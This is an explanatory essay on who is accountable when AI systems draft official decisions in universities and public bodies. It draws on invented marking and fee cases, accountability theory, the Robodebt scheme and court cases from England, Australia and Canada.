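# Who answers for AI-drafted decisions in universities and public institutions

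## What an AI-drafted decision is and who handles it

An AI-drafted decision is an official decision or piece of official advice that an AI system drafts and a member of staff then approves, changes or rejects. Universities and public bodies now produce marks, refusal letters, readings of policy and compliance advice this way. The software is usually a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, which generates text in response to a request and any documents supplied with it. Its output remains an AI draft until somebody adopts it. The reviewer is the person who checks the draft, and the sign-off is the recorded act by which a person adopts it as the institution's decision or advice.

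Requiring a reviewer to approve each AI draft formally keeps a person in charge. But one reviewer may study the whole file and rewrite the draft while another approves it after a glance, and the record can look the same in both cases. When the draft is wrong, how carefully it was reviewed affects whether the reviewer, the manager who organised the work, the institution or the system's supplier should answer for it.

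### Three cases from input to effect

Three invented cases show how many hands a draft can pass through.

An essay mark is one example of an AI-drafted decision. A supplier sells a university a marking tool. The university's learning-technology team configures it by loading the marking criteria, writing the standing instructions that accompany every essay, and choosing whether lecturers see the tool's mark before or after they read the work. A student hands in an essay, and the tool returns a mark of 58 with three paragraphs of feedback. The lecturer, as reviewer, reads the essay and the draft, keeps the 58 and releases it. Weeks later an examination board approves a spreadsheet of marks, and its chair signs off the marks although nobody on the board has read the essays. The university then counts the mark towards a degree. In Britain 60 is the usual line between a lower and an upper second,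 so two more marks could affect the student's degree class.

British universities generally charge "home" students less than "overseas" ones, and the fee ruling decides which rate applies. Suppose one university's policy asks for three years' residence in the country before the course, but disregards temporary absence for a parent's job. An applicant sends in a form, a passport, school records and a letter from a parent's employer. The admissions systems team has given the supplier's tool a copy of the policy, and the tool summarises the file on one page and drafts a letter refusing home status. An admissions officer reviews the summary and the draft, and the letter goes out under the name of the head of admissions. The university charges the higher fee, and the applicant pays it, appeals or goes elsewhere. If the systems team loaded last year's policy by mistake, every draft that season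 will be based on the wrong policy, and no individual officer is well placed to notice.

In the data-sharing case, nobody bought a tool for legal advice. A housing manager at a council wants to send a charity the names of tenants who are behind with their rent so that it can offer them debt advice, and asks the council's information officer whether this is lawful. The officer asks the general assistant that came with the supplier's office software. The IT team switched the assistant on for everyone without configuring it for legal questions. The draft answer is a conditional yes, with a reference to a section of the data protection statute. The officer tidies the draft and sends it out as the council's advice, and the manager relies on it to approve the transfer. The tenants get no decision letter and may never learn that there was any advice or how the officer produced it. If the manager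 asks the assistant instead of the officer, the same person asks the question, reviews the draft and acts on it.

Existing software already raises the question of who is at fault. Smith (2026), in *AI has moved into universities' engine room*, asks who is responsible when a plagiarism detector flags a false match: the software provider, the central team that set its thresholds, or the academic who is expected to use judgement but is under pressure to be consistent. Smith also thinks that most universities have no reliable list of where they use AI. Smith gives this as an opinion rather than a count, but the data-sharing case suggests how it could happen, since a council or university can acquire a drafting tool through an ordinary software upgrade.

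### What the AI contributes

AI "drafts" vary widely in how much work they leave to the person. A tool could contribute to the fee ruling in any of these ways, and real tools often combine several.

| What the AI system does | In the fee case | What the officer still does |
|---|---|---|
| Decides | Applies the policy and issues the letter | Deals with complaints afterwards |
| Recommends | Proposes refusal, with reasons | Accepts the proposal or departs from it |
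| Drafts | Writes the refusal letter | Edits, approves or rejects the wording, and the outcome with it |
| Summarises | Condenses forty pages to one | Applies the policy, often to the one page |
| Flags | Marks some files as doubtful | Examines those files and passes the rest |

Canada's federal directive on automated decision-making applies broadly. It covers administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* classifies showing an officer a score, recommendation or summary during the process as partial automation, even when the officer makes the final decision. The directive therefore covers a summary of client information for an eligibility ruling. It does not cover a summary of an unclassified news article for colleagues. It also excludes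 a program that applies an age limit straight from a regulation, because the program replaces nobody's judgement.

The fee case shows why it makes sense to include summaries. Suppose the applicant spent two of the three years in Dubai, where the parent's employer had sent the family on a fixed-term posting. The employer explains this in a letter on page 31 of the file. The one-page summary gives the Dubai dates but leaves out the letter. It makes no recommendation, yet an officer who correctly applies the policy to that page will refuse home status. To catch the error, the officer has to read the file, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

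*Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 17 people who work on or with AI in British public services, reports a similar case. One participant described a social worker who had Copilot summarise an assessment and found that the summary "called out something completely different". The participant said the client might not have received the right care plan if the social worker had not read the summary. This is one second-hand account and doesn't show how often summaries go wrong, but it shows that an error in a summary can affect a decision as much as an error in a recommendation.

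It also matters whether the human judgement comes before or after the draft. Felix's *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?*, an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, describes an academic working each way. Thrishantha Nanayakkara reads a student's report, records about ten minutes of spoken comments, has ChatGPT organise them into written feedback, and checks the result. Robert Chatley has used language models to assess weekly coding exercises on a module of about 230 students. The model compares each submission with a detailed rubric, and a separate non-AI algorithm calculates a mark worth a small part of the module. Nanayakkara judges the work before the AI drafts anything, whereas Chatley's model makes the initial assessment of each student's work and the lecturer's main contribution comes earlier, through the rubric.

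That doesn't necessarily make the marks worse. Chatley compared the tool's output with human feedback from earlier years and reports that where the two differed significantly, the tool was usually right and the human marker had missed something. But this is one lecturer's experience with code, for which a rubric can be very specific. AI marking looks less promising for essays. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports researchers' conclusion that language models give no reliable indication of how students perform.

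### How a language model writes a draft

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far, including the instructions, the essay or case file, and anything it has already generated, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the draft is complete. The probabilities come from training. The supplier first adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts a vast body of writing well, then trains it further on answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

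That basic loop has no step that checks a sentence against the facts. A model can therefore write a statutory reference, a date of residence or a quotation in the usual form but with the wrong contents. In the data-sharing advice, "section 35" and "section 53" would read equally well. Engineers call such false details hallucinations. They are hard for reviewers to catch because an AI draft usually lacks the clumsy prose that often reveals a colleague's shaky knowledge.

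Suppliers can reduce the problem by building tools that search the university's policies or the statute book, add the relevant passages to the model's input, and run further checks on a draft before anyone sees it. But the search may still fetch last year's policy, and the model may misdescribe a passage that is correct and current. In *AI in Local Government*, Fenning (2026) gives hallucinations and bias as reasons why councils still need careful human supervision, and adds that the cost of supervision can rule out some uses.

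The same essay can get different marks because many tools pick the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose that, for the mark, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to 62, 0.3 to 65 and 0.2 to 58. On average, one run in five then puts the essay below the 60 threshold. The chance that two independent runs agree is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so they disagree more often than not.

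A setting called the temperature, T, controls the spread. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the mark of 58 comes up about one time in ten, and as T approaches zero the program always picks 62. Real tools often generate feedback or reasoning before the mark, so chance enters earlier and in more places than in this example. Even at the lowest setting, small rounding differences in the supplier's computers can change the result when two options are almost equally likely. The supplier may also replace the model halfway through the marking season, and a change in the configuring team's instructions alters the probabilities.

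A tool can give repeatable marks that are inaccurate, for example by returning 62 every time for an essay that deserved 70. The spread between runs still matters to the lecturer in the invented case, who sees a single 58 and cannot tell that most runs would have scored the essay above 60.

### The person in the loop

The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before an AI output takes effect. This definition sets no standard for the quality of that act. *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, a University of Kent staff blog post, gives the example of an imagined student-support service. An AI system categorises a student's message, recommends a priority, drafts a reply and suggests which team should take the case. A member of staff sees a summary and three options: approve, edit or refer. The workflow diagram includes a human decision point, but by then the software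 has already selected what counts as relevant and presented one action as the default. According to the post, a human in the loop can still be enough in some settings if that person has a clear role, the right information and sufficient time.

Time and information may not be enough, because people do not read a draft neutrally. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it, or to miss what it fails to flag. An admissions officer shows this bias by approving the refusal despite having the employer's letter at hand, or by never looking for the letter because it was not in the summary. Anchoring is the tendency to give a number closer to one already seen. A lecturer who would have given the essay 66 unaided gives it 61 after seeing the drafted mark of 58. Experiments can measure how strong these effects are. Anchoring matters for allocating responsibility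 because the learning-technology team, by choosing when lecturers see the drafted mark, has some influence over marks it never reviews.

### How common AI drafts are

University staff now use AI routinely, but far fewer appear to use it to make judgements such as grading. The Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026) found that 77% of faculty use AI in their teaching, up from 61% in 2025, though the share in the United States and Canada was 54%. Much of teaching, however, is preparation. The University of British Columbia (UBC) asked its faculty about particular tasks in February and March 2026. Of the 489 who answered, 59% used generative AI for teaching-related work. Among those 288 users, 59% created course materials with it, 18% wrote or drafted feedback to students and only 7% graded with it, which is about 20 people, or 4% of everyone who answered.

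Administrative use seems to go further. EDUCAUSE, the American higher-education technology association, and its partners surveyed 1,960 university employees, mostly managers and professional staff in the United States, for *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education* (January 2026). About 94% had used AI tools for work in the previous six months, although people who answer a survey about AI are probably keener on it than their colleagues. Summarising long documents or meetings was among the most common uses, at 61%, while 40% reported using AI to write policies or procedures and 6% to screen applications. The policy figure deserves more attention than it gets, because another AI tool may later apply a rule that began as an AI draft.

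For public bodies the evidence is patchier. Fenning reviewed 101 published case studies from British local government and found that 30 involved generative AI, more than any other type of system. Copilot was the product councils named most often. Much of this work was note-taking, translation and report drafting, but some councils were using or trialling AI to review planning applications and to help complete support plans for children with special educational needs. Councils choose which projects to publicise, so the collection shows the range of uses better than their frequency. *Report finds uneven AI readiness across councils* (Eichler, 2026) describes a study of 208 councils, many of them still in the earliest stages of digital development. In central government, 63% of departments have a formal AI strategy, up from 35% in 2025, according to *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI*,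 an article on the trade site Compare the Cloud. None of these figures measures how many decisions start as AI drafts.

Institutions may not know that number themselves. In the EDUCAUSE survey, 56% of respondents had done work with AI tools that their institution did not provide, and only 54% knew of a policy or guideline on such use. Participants told Lyu and colleagues about council staff who secretly use ChatGPT and paste internal case notes into it. A refusal letter drafted this way goes out under an officer's name like any other, and neither the applicant nor the head of admissions has reason to ask how it was drafted.

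## What it means to be accountable for a decision

Accountability is the duty to give an account of a decision, such as how a university came to refuse an applicant, to somebody who can act on the answer. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an organisation, and the forum can be a person, such as a manager or minister, or a body, such as a court, parliament or audit office.

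Suppose the student in the invented marking case appeals against the 58. The forum is the university's appeal panel, which can ask the lecturer how they reached the mark, find the answer inadequate and send the essay back. Only publishing a web page about the university's marking tools would be transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition of accountability but not a form of it, because publishing information doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions.

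Bovens also separates accountability from control, which is exercised in advance. Telling a lecturer to read every essay before opening the tool's mark is control. The lecturer is held accountable afterwards, when they have to explain whether they followed the instruction. The consequences can be mild. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose penalties, but Bovens still counts them as forums because they can be very effective at getting people redress.

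A public body can have to answer to several forums for one decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The council in the data-sharing case might have to answer to elected councillors, a court, a regulator and a tenants' group. The court would ask whether the transfer was lawful, while the councillors might care more about whether it helped anyone. Saying who is accountable therefore also requires saying to whom and for what. The lecturer may have to explain their marking to the head of department, and the university may have to explain its procedures to an ombudsman. The supplier normally answers to the university under a contract and owes the student no account.

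### Cause, blame, role and liability

People use "responsible" in at least four other senses, and the marking case shows how they differ. Suppose careful markers working unaided would have given 62 instead of 58, and the student misses an upper second because of the error.

Causal responsibility is the easiest to establish. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) gives the usual test: a person is a cause of an outcome if it would not have happened without something they did or failed to do. The supplier's engineers meet that test, as do the learning-technology team that showed lecturers the mark first, the lecturer who kept it, and the student who submitted the essay. The tool is also a cause, but it cannot be an actor in Bovens's sense. Although it can generate an explanation on request, it has no duty to give one and faces no consequences if the explanation is poor.

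Moral blame requires more. On the standard view, which Thompson adopts, people are to blame for what they did only if they were neither compelled nor excusably ignorant, and blame comes in degrees. A lecturer who didn't read the essay because they wanted to get home early deserves more blame than one who read every page but whose mark drifted towards the one the AI suggested.

Role responsibility consists of the duties attached to a post, which exist before anything goes wrong. The lecturer has to judge the essay. The chair of the examination board has to make sure that the marking process was sound, but is not expected to read every essay.

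Legal liability concerns who must pay or face a penalty under rules that a court applies, and the law has its own tests for who made a decision. Some forms of civil liability require only a fairly simple causal link, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention.

Accountability and blame can fall on different people. The careful lecturer owes the appeal panel an account but deserves little blame. The learning-technology team may deserve some blame if it knew about anchoring when it chose the display, but the panel is unlikely to ask the team for an account.

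### Many hands

Many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) named this the problem of many hands, long before anyone drafted decisions with AI. Thompson argued that blaming whoever is at the top distorts the idea of responsibility, and so does blaming everybody together. Thompson preferred to ask what each person caused and could have done differently.

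Bovens identifies four ways a forum can deal with many hands. The table applies them to the fee case in which the systems team loaded last year's policy.

| Strategy | Who answers | In the fee case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The organisation | The university explains the error and refunds the fee | No individual has to explain anything |
| Hierarchical | The person at the top | The head of admissions answers, then questions the staff | The head may have had little to do with the error |
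| Collective | Any member | Any admissions employee answers for all of it | An officer who followed instructions fares no better than the person who loaded the wrong file |
| Individual | Each person, for their own part | The systems team answers for the policy file, the officer for the check | The forum has to find out who did what |

Bovens thinks the collective strategy suits only special cases, such as small bodies that decide together. An examination board might be such a body. The individual strategy is the fairest and takes the most work.

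Thompson thinks personal responsibility can go further than people assume, because many familiar excuses fail. A lecturer might argue that any colleague would also have kept the tool's mark of 58, but if every colleague could use that excuse, nobody would be responsible. Ignorance fails as an excuse when it is negligent. Senior officials need not have foreseen a particular mistake to be responsible for it, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Perhaps nobody is responsible for "the wrong degree class", but somebody decided that lecturers would see the tool's mark first.

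Even so, Thompson accepts that the faults, taken together, may be less serious than the harm they cause. For example, a dozen small, forgivable lapses can lead to a season of wrong refusals.

### The responsibility gap

With AI, there may be no blameworthy lapse. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people can fairly be held responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives. With ordinary products, the instructions for use determine who had control. A householder who burns the house down while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

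Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a costly missed meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, in which nobody had enough control to take responsibility.

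In a footnote, Matthias rejects an obvious remedy for a system that diagnoses lung cancer, which is to have a human expert verify each output and take responsibility for it. The system was meant for places without an expert, and if every machine could have a controlling expert, "nobody would need the machine in the first place".

Universities and councils have adopted roughly the arrangement in that footnote. They do have people who can mark essays and read case files, but the economic half of Matthias's objection still applies. Unless the institution wants a second opinion, a drafting tool pays for itself only if reviewing takes less work than the job used to, and some of the work saved may be the checking.

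The gap looks narrower for AI drafts than for Matthias's lifts, though, because a drafting tool does not usually learn from each file it handles. Nobody can predict one particular draft, but a university can run the tool on several hundred old essays and count the errors. Thompson's rule about ignorance then applies to whoever decided to use the tool, because they knew, or should have known, that mistakes of that kind were likely. The gap remains only for errors that no reasonable trial would have revealed.

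### The nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that blame will fall on whoever is closest, rather than on nobody, as Matthias feared. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she borrows the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

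One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Managers had put up with a troublesome filter for weeks. When the cooling system failed, a relief valve stuck open. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error. Later expert reports described the poor controls and the management failures, but the first explanation persisted. The admissions officer who relies on a one-page summary is in a comparable position, because the fact that should change the decision is missing from the screen.

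Elish also describes a case in which the manufacturer was blamed rather than the operator. In the mid-1980s a computerised radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its display indicated to the technician that no dose had been delivered. Elish points out that months of inquiry had preceded the publicity, and that the technician could detect the fault only from patients' reports of pain. On this account, crumple zones are more likely when an accident makes news immediately and the operator appears to have had a chance to intervene.

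Elish's account interprets a few famous accidents, mainly how the American public saw them, and it can't show how often reviewers of AI drafts get the blame. Most wrong fee rulings never make the news, so one of Elish's two conditions, news coverage, is usually missing. The other, a person who had a chance to step in, is always met, because a reviewer has that chance by definition and the sign-off proves it.

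### Tracking and tracing

If blaming the nearest person is often unfair, it would help to know how much control a person needs before blame is fair. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. Being "in the loop" is not enough, in their view. They developed these conditions for weapons but meant them to apply more widely.

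Tracking requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. An image classifier failed this requirement when it learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave good results but would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Staff can test the fee tool in a similar way without understanding how the model works internally. They can take the file with the employer's letter on page 31, make a copy without the letter, and run both versions several times. Under the policy, the letter should change the outcome. If the drafts come out the same either way, the tool is not responding to the reason that the policy makes decisive.

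Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what its effects may be. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this fails when programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. The same can happen in a university. The learning-technology team has seen a tool's marks vary from run to run but thinks marks are the lecturers' business, while the lecturer accepts responsibility for a mark but believes the tool would give it again.

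The two philosophers also say that operators have a duty before they start work. A pilot should check, or have others check, whether the aircraft's systems will allow the pilot to do what the job demands. A pilot who skips that check may be responsible for a later accident even if by then nothing could have prevented it. But pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if those people failed, responsibility traces back to them. Designers must not make the check unduly difficult. By analogy, a reviewer ought to ask whether they can see the source documents, and the manager and supplier ought to make that easy to find out.

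Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A university might meet both even if it deliberately configured its tool to refuse doubtful cases so that it could collect the higher fee, although it would then be clear who was to blame.

### The argument from signature

Institutions often treat the sign-off as settling who is accountable. They seldom spell out why, but the reasoning seems to go like this:

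1. Whoever signs a decision has the authority to refuse it.
2. Authority to refuse a decision is control over it.
3. Control over a decision makes a person accountable for it.
4. So whoever signs a decision is accountable for it.

Consider a reviewer of fee rulings who has a seven-hour shift, a target of 400 files and one minute for each. The screen shows the summary and the draft letter but not the file. Sending a draft back takes a further 20 minutes. Suppose 5% of the drafts are wrong, which is 20 a day. (All these figures are invented.)

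Premise 1 is true on paper, because the reviewer may refuse any draft. But 400 files at a minute each take up 400 of the shift's 420 minutes, which leaves time to send back only one. The lack of time doesn't fully excuse the reviewer. Thompson argues that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked the choices available, and that the fair question is what those choices realistically were. This reviewer could miss the target or complain about it. How much blame they deserve for doing neither depends on how much either would have harmed them.

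Premise 2 is weaker. Without the file, a correct refusal and a mistaken one look alike, so the veto lets the reviewer change outcomes without being able to correct them. A reviewer who rejects one draft a day at random will reject a wrong one about once in 20 working days, and will see about 400 wrong drafts in that time. Real reviewers would do somewhat better, since some errors are visible in the draft itself, but not in cases like the Dubai posting.

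More time and full access might still not be enough. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher who runs an AI company, describes a recruiter who works from an AI-ranked shortlist. The recruiter can override the ranking but has never examined what the system counts as a "high performer". Walton concludes that the firm can trace the decision to someone who never judged the standard behind it.

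That may be too much to expect of the person who signs a decision. Officials have long applied rules that other people wrote, and nobody expects an admissions officer to have written the fees policy. Walton's point is stronger when no one with authority approved the standard. If the systems team paraphrased "temporary absence" in the tool's instructions and nobody checked the paraphrase, every officer is applying a rule that the university never adopted.

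People can be accountable for decisions they don't control, and control doesn't always make them accountable. A housing manager who consults an AI assistant alone has full control of the tenants' data but may never have to explain to anyone why it was shared. A head of admissions whose name is on a refusal letter has to answer for the refusal because of the post, even without having seen the file. In Bovens's sense, people are accountable when they have a duty to explain their conduct to a forum, and a signature can create that duty whether or not the signer controlled the decision.

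The reviewer owes an account of the decision, and a forum may reasonably begin there, but having to answer for a decision does not by itself make someone to blame for it. In this case, an honest reviewer would say that they had a minute, a summary and a target to meet, which would give the forum good reason to call the manager next.

One could defend the stronger reading on the practical ground that people may take more care when their name is on a letter. But Thompson's remarks on incentives suggest that penalties are less likely to work when people could not reasonably think themselves responsible for what is being penalized. The reviewer with no file cannot take more care except by refusing to sign.

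### When the institution answers instead

Under Bovens's corporate strategy, the university itself explains the refusal, corrects it and returns the money, so the applicant doesn't have to wait for anyone to identify a culprit. That can be the right result even if every employee behaved well. Suppose the systems team tried the summariser on 200 old files, none of which happened to involve a posting abroad, and the officer followed sensible instructions. The applicant would still have paid too much, and the university would still owe an explanation.

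Philosophers disagree about whether a group can be to blame when no member is. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) attribute to Philip Pettit the claim that this "problem of no hands" can occur, but they object that such conclusions are too quick. The dispute may matter little in practice. Thompson points out that a court can fine an organisation, or the public can condemn it, without first deciding whether it is a moral agent.

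Thompson objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible. Its members suffer the consequences anyway, including those who did nothing wrong, and the people who could have prevented the error have little reason to behave differently. Thompson's example is the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. It deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said that blaming them would have "blown the commission apart". Critics complained that the result was a theory of government in which nobody was ever at fault. The EDU Ledger's *Who, Me?* (2026), an opinion piece on AI, makes a similar complaint about institutions that pass blame along a complex workflow even though humans remain in the loop.

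Thompson proposes making specific people responsible for the organisation's design, so that everyone will know whom to ask if a known weakness is neglected. These overseers need to know the work well and be independent of the people they oversee. The two requirements conflict because the people who know a system best tend to be friends with those who run it. Some institutions' AI policies now name responsible officers. The fee tool's overseer might have a duty to notice that reviewers have a minute per file and to get that changed.

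The corporate and individual strategies are compatible if the corporate one comes first. The applicant should get an answer and a refund from the university within weeks. Somebody must also work out who should have done what, though that can take longer.

### Robodebt as a test of many hands

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how far an inquiry can trace responsibility among the many people involved in a decision. The scheme used rule-based automation, not generative AI. It took a benefit recipient's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits while out of work for the other half. Averaging gives $1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden income while out of work. Recipients then had to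 show that the debt was wrong.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2020 and wrongfully took about $721 million from around 381,000 people, according to SBS News. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes published its findings in July 2023. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in his statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

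Ministers, departmental staff and government lawyers all took part in the scheme, and the commission blamed individuals as well as the system. It found that Scott Morrison, a minister at the time and later prime minister, took the proposal to cabinet without necessary information or the warning that it required a change in the law, according to The New Daily (2023). Morrison rejects all the adverse findings as wrong and unsubstantiated, in a statement carried by SBS News. Holmes also referred several people, in a sealed chapter, to bodies including the federal police and the public service commission, The Conversation reported.

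The finding about Morrison follows Thompson's advice because it concerns one person and one narrowly described act, not "the Robodebt disaster". On this evidence, many people contributed, but their individual roles could be traced.

Tracing them took an exceptional forum, a commission that cost $30 million and produced a 990-page report three years after the scheme had ended. QLS Proctor, a Queensland legal magazine, quotes the commission's dismay that the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the appeals tribunal had not hindered the scheme. A student disputing a mark of 58 will have only an appeal panel and perhaps an ombudsman.

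Robodebt was also easier to investigate than an AI draft in one respect, because its formula was fixed. Anyone with the income figures could repeat the calculation and see the error. Matthias's gap hardly arises there, because the method did what its designers intended. A panel investigating why a language model gave an essay a 58 may run the essay through the model again and get a 62. Unless someone kept the original instructions and output and recorded the model version, the panel will have little evidence beyond the reviewer's memory.

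## Who decides in law when AI writes the draft

Legislation usually gives a public power to a particular office-holder, such as a minister, a tax commissioner or a visa officer. A court can set aside a decision made by someone without that authority, however sensible the decision was. So the first public-law question about an AI-drafted decision, before its quality, is whether the official who holds the power made it. Under data-protection law, it also matters whether a person's part in the decision was more than a formality. A quick sign-off might meet the public-law requirement but not the data-protection one.

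### Powers that belong to a named official

English law has long accepted that ministers cannot use all their powers in person. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food manufacturer challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because a civil servant had made the decision and the minister had never considered it. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have more functions than one person could perform, so an official's decision counts in law as the minister's own. The minister must answer to Parliament for that decision, and for choosing an official too junior for the task.

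The Carltona principle covers government departments. English and Welsh councils need a formal delegation, and section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 lets them delegate to a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council. Universities delegate through their own statutes and schemes. An AI system doesn't fit any of these categories. It doesn't fit Lord Greene's reasoning either. Treating a minister and an official as one is justified because the minister can discipline the official and has to defend the official's work in Parliament.

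A council can argue that the officer still decides when software works like a calculator and only does arithmetic, but the argument weakens as the software takes on more of the judgement. Some legislatures have settled the matter by passing statutes that let computers make decisions. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions as long as an officer is responsible for its operation. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) cites a count of 29 Australian provisions, across 11 federal agencies, that let computers decide on an officer's behalf.

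An authorised person's signature on an AI draft does not conclusively show that they made the decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from good farmland. The housing minister had the power to decide the company's appeal and formally did so, but followed a policy of refusing such appeals whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

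An officer who adopts every AI draft unless something looks obviously wrong may be doing much the same. This would be harder to prove, because the housing minister had set out the policy in the decision letter, and few officers will put in writing that they always follow the draft.

### The letter nobody read

The closest case to a test of unread drafts, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2018), involved a template rather than AI. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest for paying late. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. An authorised officer, Mr Celantano, discussed the request with both men, but he and Pintarich came away with different ideas of what they had agreed.

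On 8 December 2014 Celantano keyed some details into a system that produced standard letters. The resulting letter accepted payment of $839,115.43 by the end of January and said this included the estimated interest. In fact, the amount covered the tax and only about $18,000 of the interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out, and could not explain in court how the sentence about interest had got into it. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake, and in May 2016 it waived only a small part of the interest.

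Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not use it again. The case therefore depended on whether the letter recorded a decision about the interest. All three judges thought the letter's natural meaning was that the office would accept the lump sum in full settlement. The two in the majority still held that there had been no decision, because a decision to waive interest required both a conclusion reached by somebody with authority and an outward act expressing it. Celantano had performed the act but had not reached the conclusion, and he did not think he was allowed to waive so much, although in law he was.

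The majority conceded that this might seem unfair and might leave people unable to rely on official letters, but thought the situation was unlikely to arise very often.

Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. Such an official could not disown the letter by saying they had meant something else. Kerr also noted that the tax office stood by the part of the letter that set the payment date. He thought the expectation that a human mind reaches a conclusion first "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

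In October 2018 the High Court declined to hear a further appeal, which Huggins calls a missed opportunity. The ruling left some arguments undecided. The tax office chose not to argue that the letter was a mistaken decision that it could lawfully remake. Pintarich tried to argue that the letter created a contract, or that the office could not go back on a promise he had relied on, but the judges refused to consider these arguments because he had raised them too late. Another taxpayer with the same letter might win on one of those grounds.

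The majority's test looks easy to pass when AI writes the draft. An officer who reads a one-page summary, decides to refuse the application and approves the draft refusal has reached a conclusion, even if it took a minute. But if the officer approves forty letters in a batch without opening them, the officer has probably not reached a conclusion on any of them. An applicant refused in that batch could argue that the application is still undecided and that the agency must now consider it.

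If an officer sends a favourable letter without reading it, the agency can use that failure as a reason not to honour the letter. Celantano's evidence about his state of mind settled the case, and nobody who receives an AI-drafted letter can know whether the officer could give similar evidence. Kerr's test avoids this problem because it holds the agency to whatever it sends. But it would disadvantage people who receive refusals that no officer read, because those refusals would also be decisions and the applicants would have to find some other fault in them.

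### Canadian courts read the reasons

Canadian judges have more experience with software used in decision-making, because the immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has used it on a large scale. The leading case is the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, applied for a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators. A visa officer in Ankara refused the application, partly because the business plan projected large profits in the first year without evidence of any clients. Haghshenas objected that the decision relied on artificial intelligence, namely a program called Chinook.

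Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input but found that a visa officer had made the decision, so the use of AI was "irrelevant". The court had to decide whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable, and Brown thought that treating the software as a separate ground would "elevate process over substance". For a decision to be reasonable under the Supreme Court's 2019 *Vavilov* ruling, the official's reasoning must be coherent and must justify the result in light of the facts and the law. Judges look for that justification mainly in the reasons the official gave.

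*Haghshenas* is weaker authority on AI drafts than it appears, because Chinook is apparently not AI. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) cites the department's description of it as an Excel-based tool that displays information from the main case system. Chinook does help with drafting, however. According to the Federal Court in *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), one part sorts an applicant's details into columns, and another offers ready-made reasons for refusal that the officer can adapt. *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* (Mach, 2026) reports that most immigration lawyers first heard of Chinook in 2021, when an official described it in an affidavit, three years after officers began using it.

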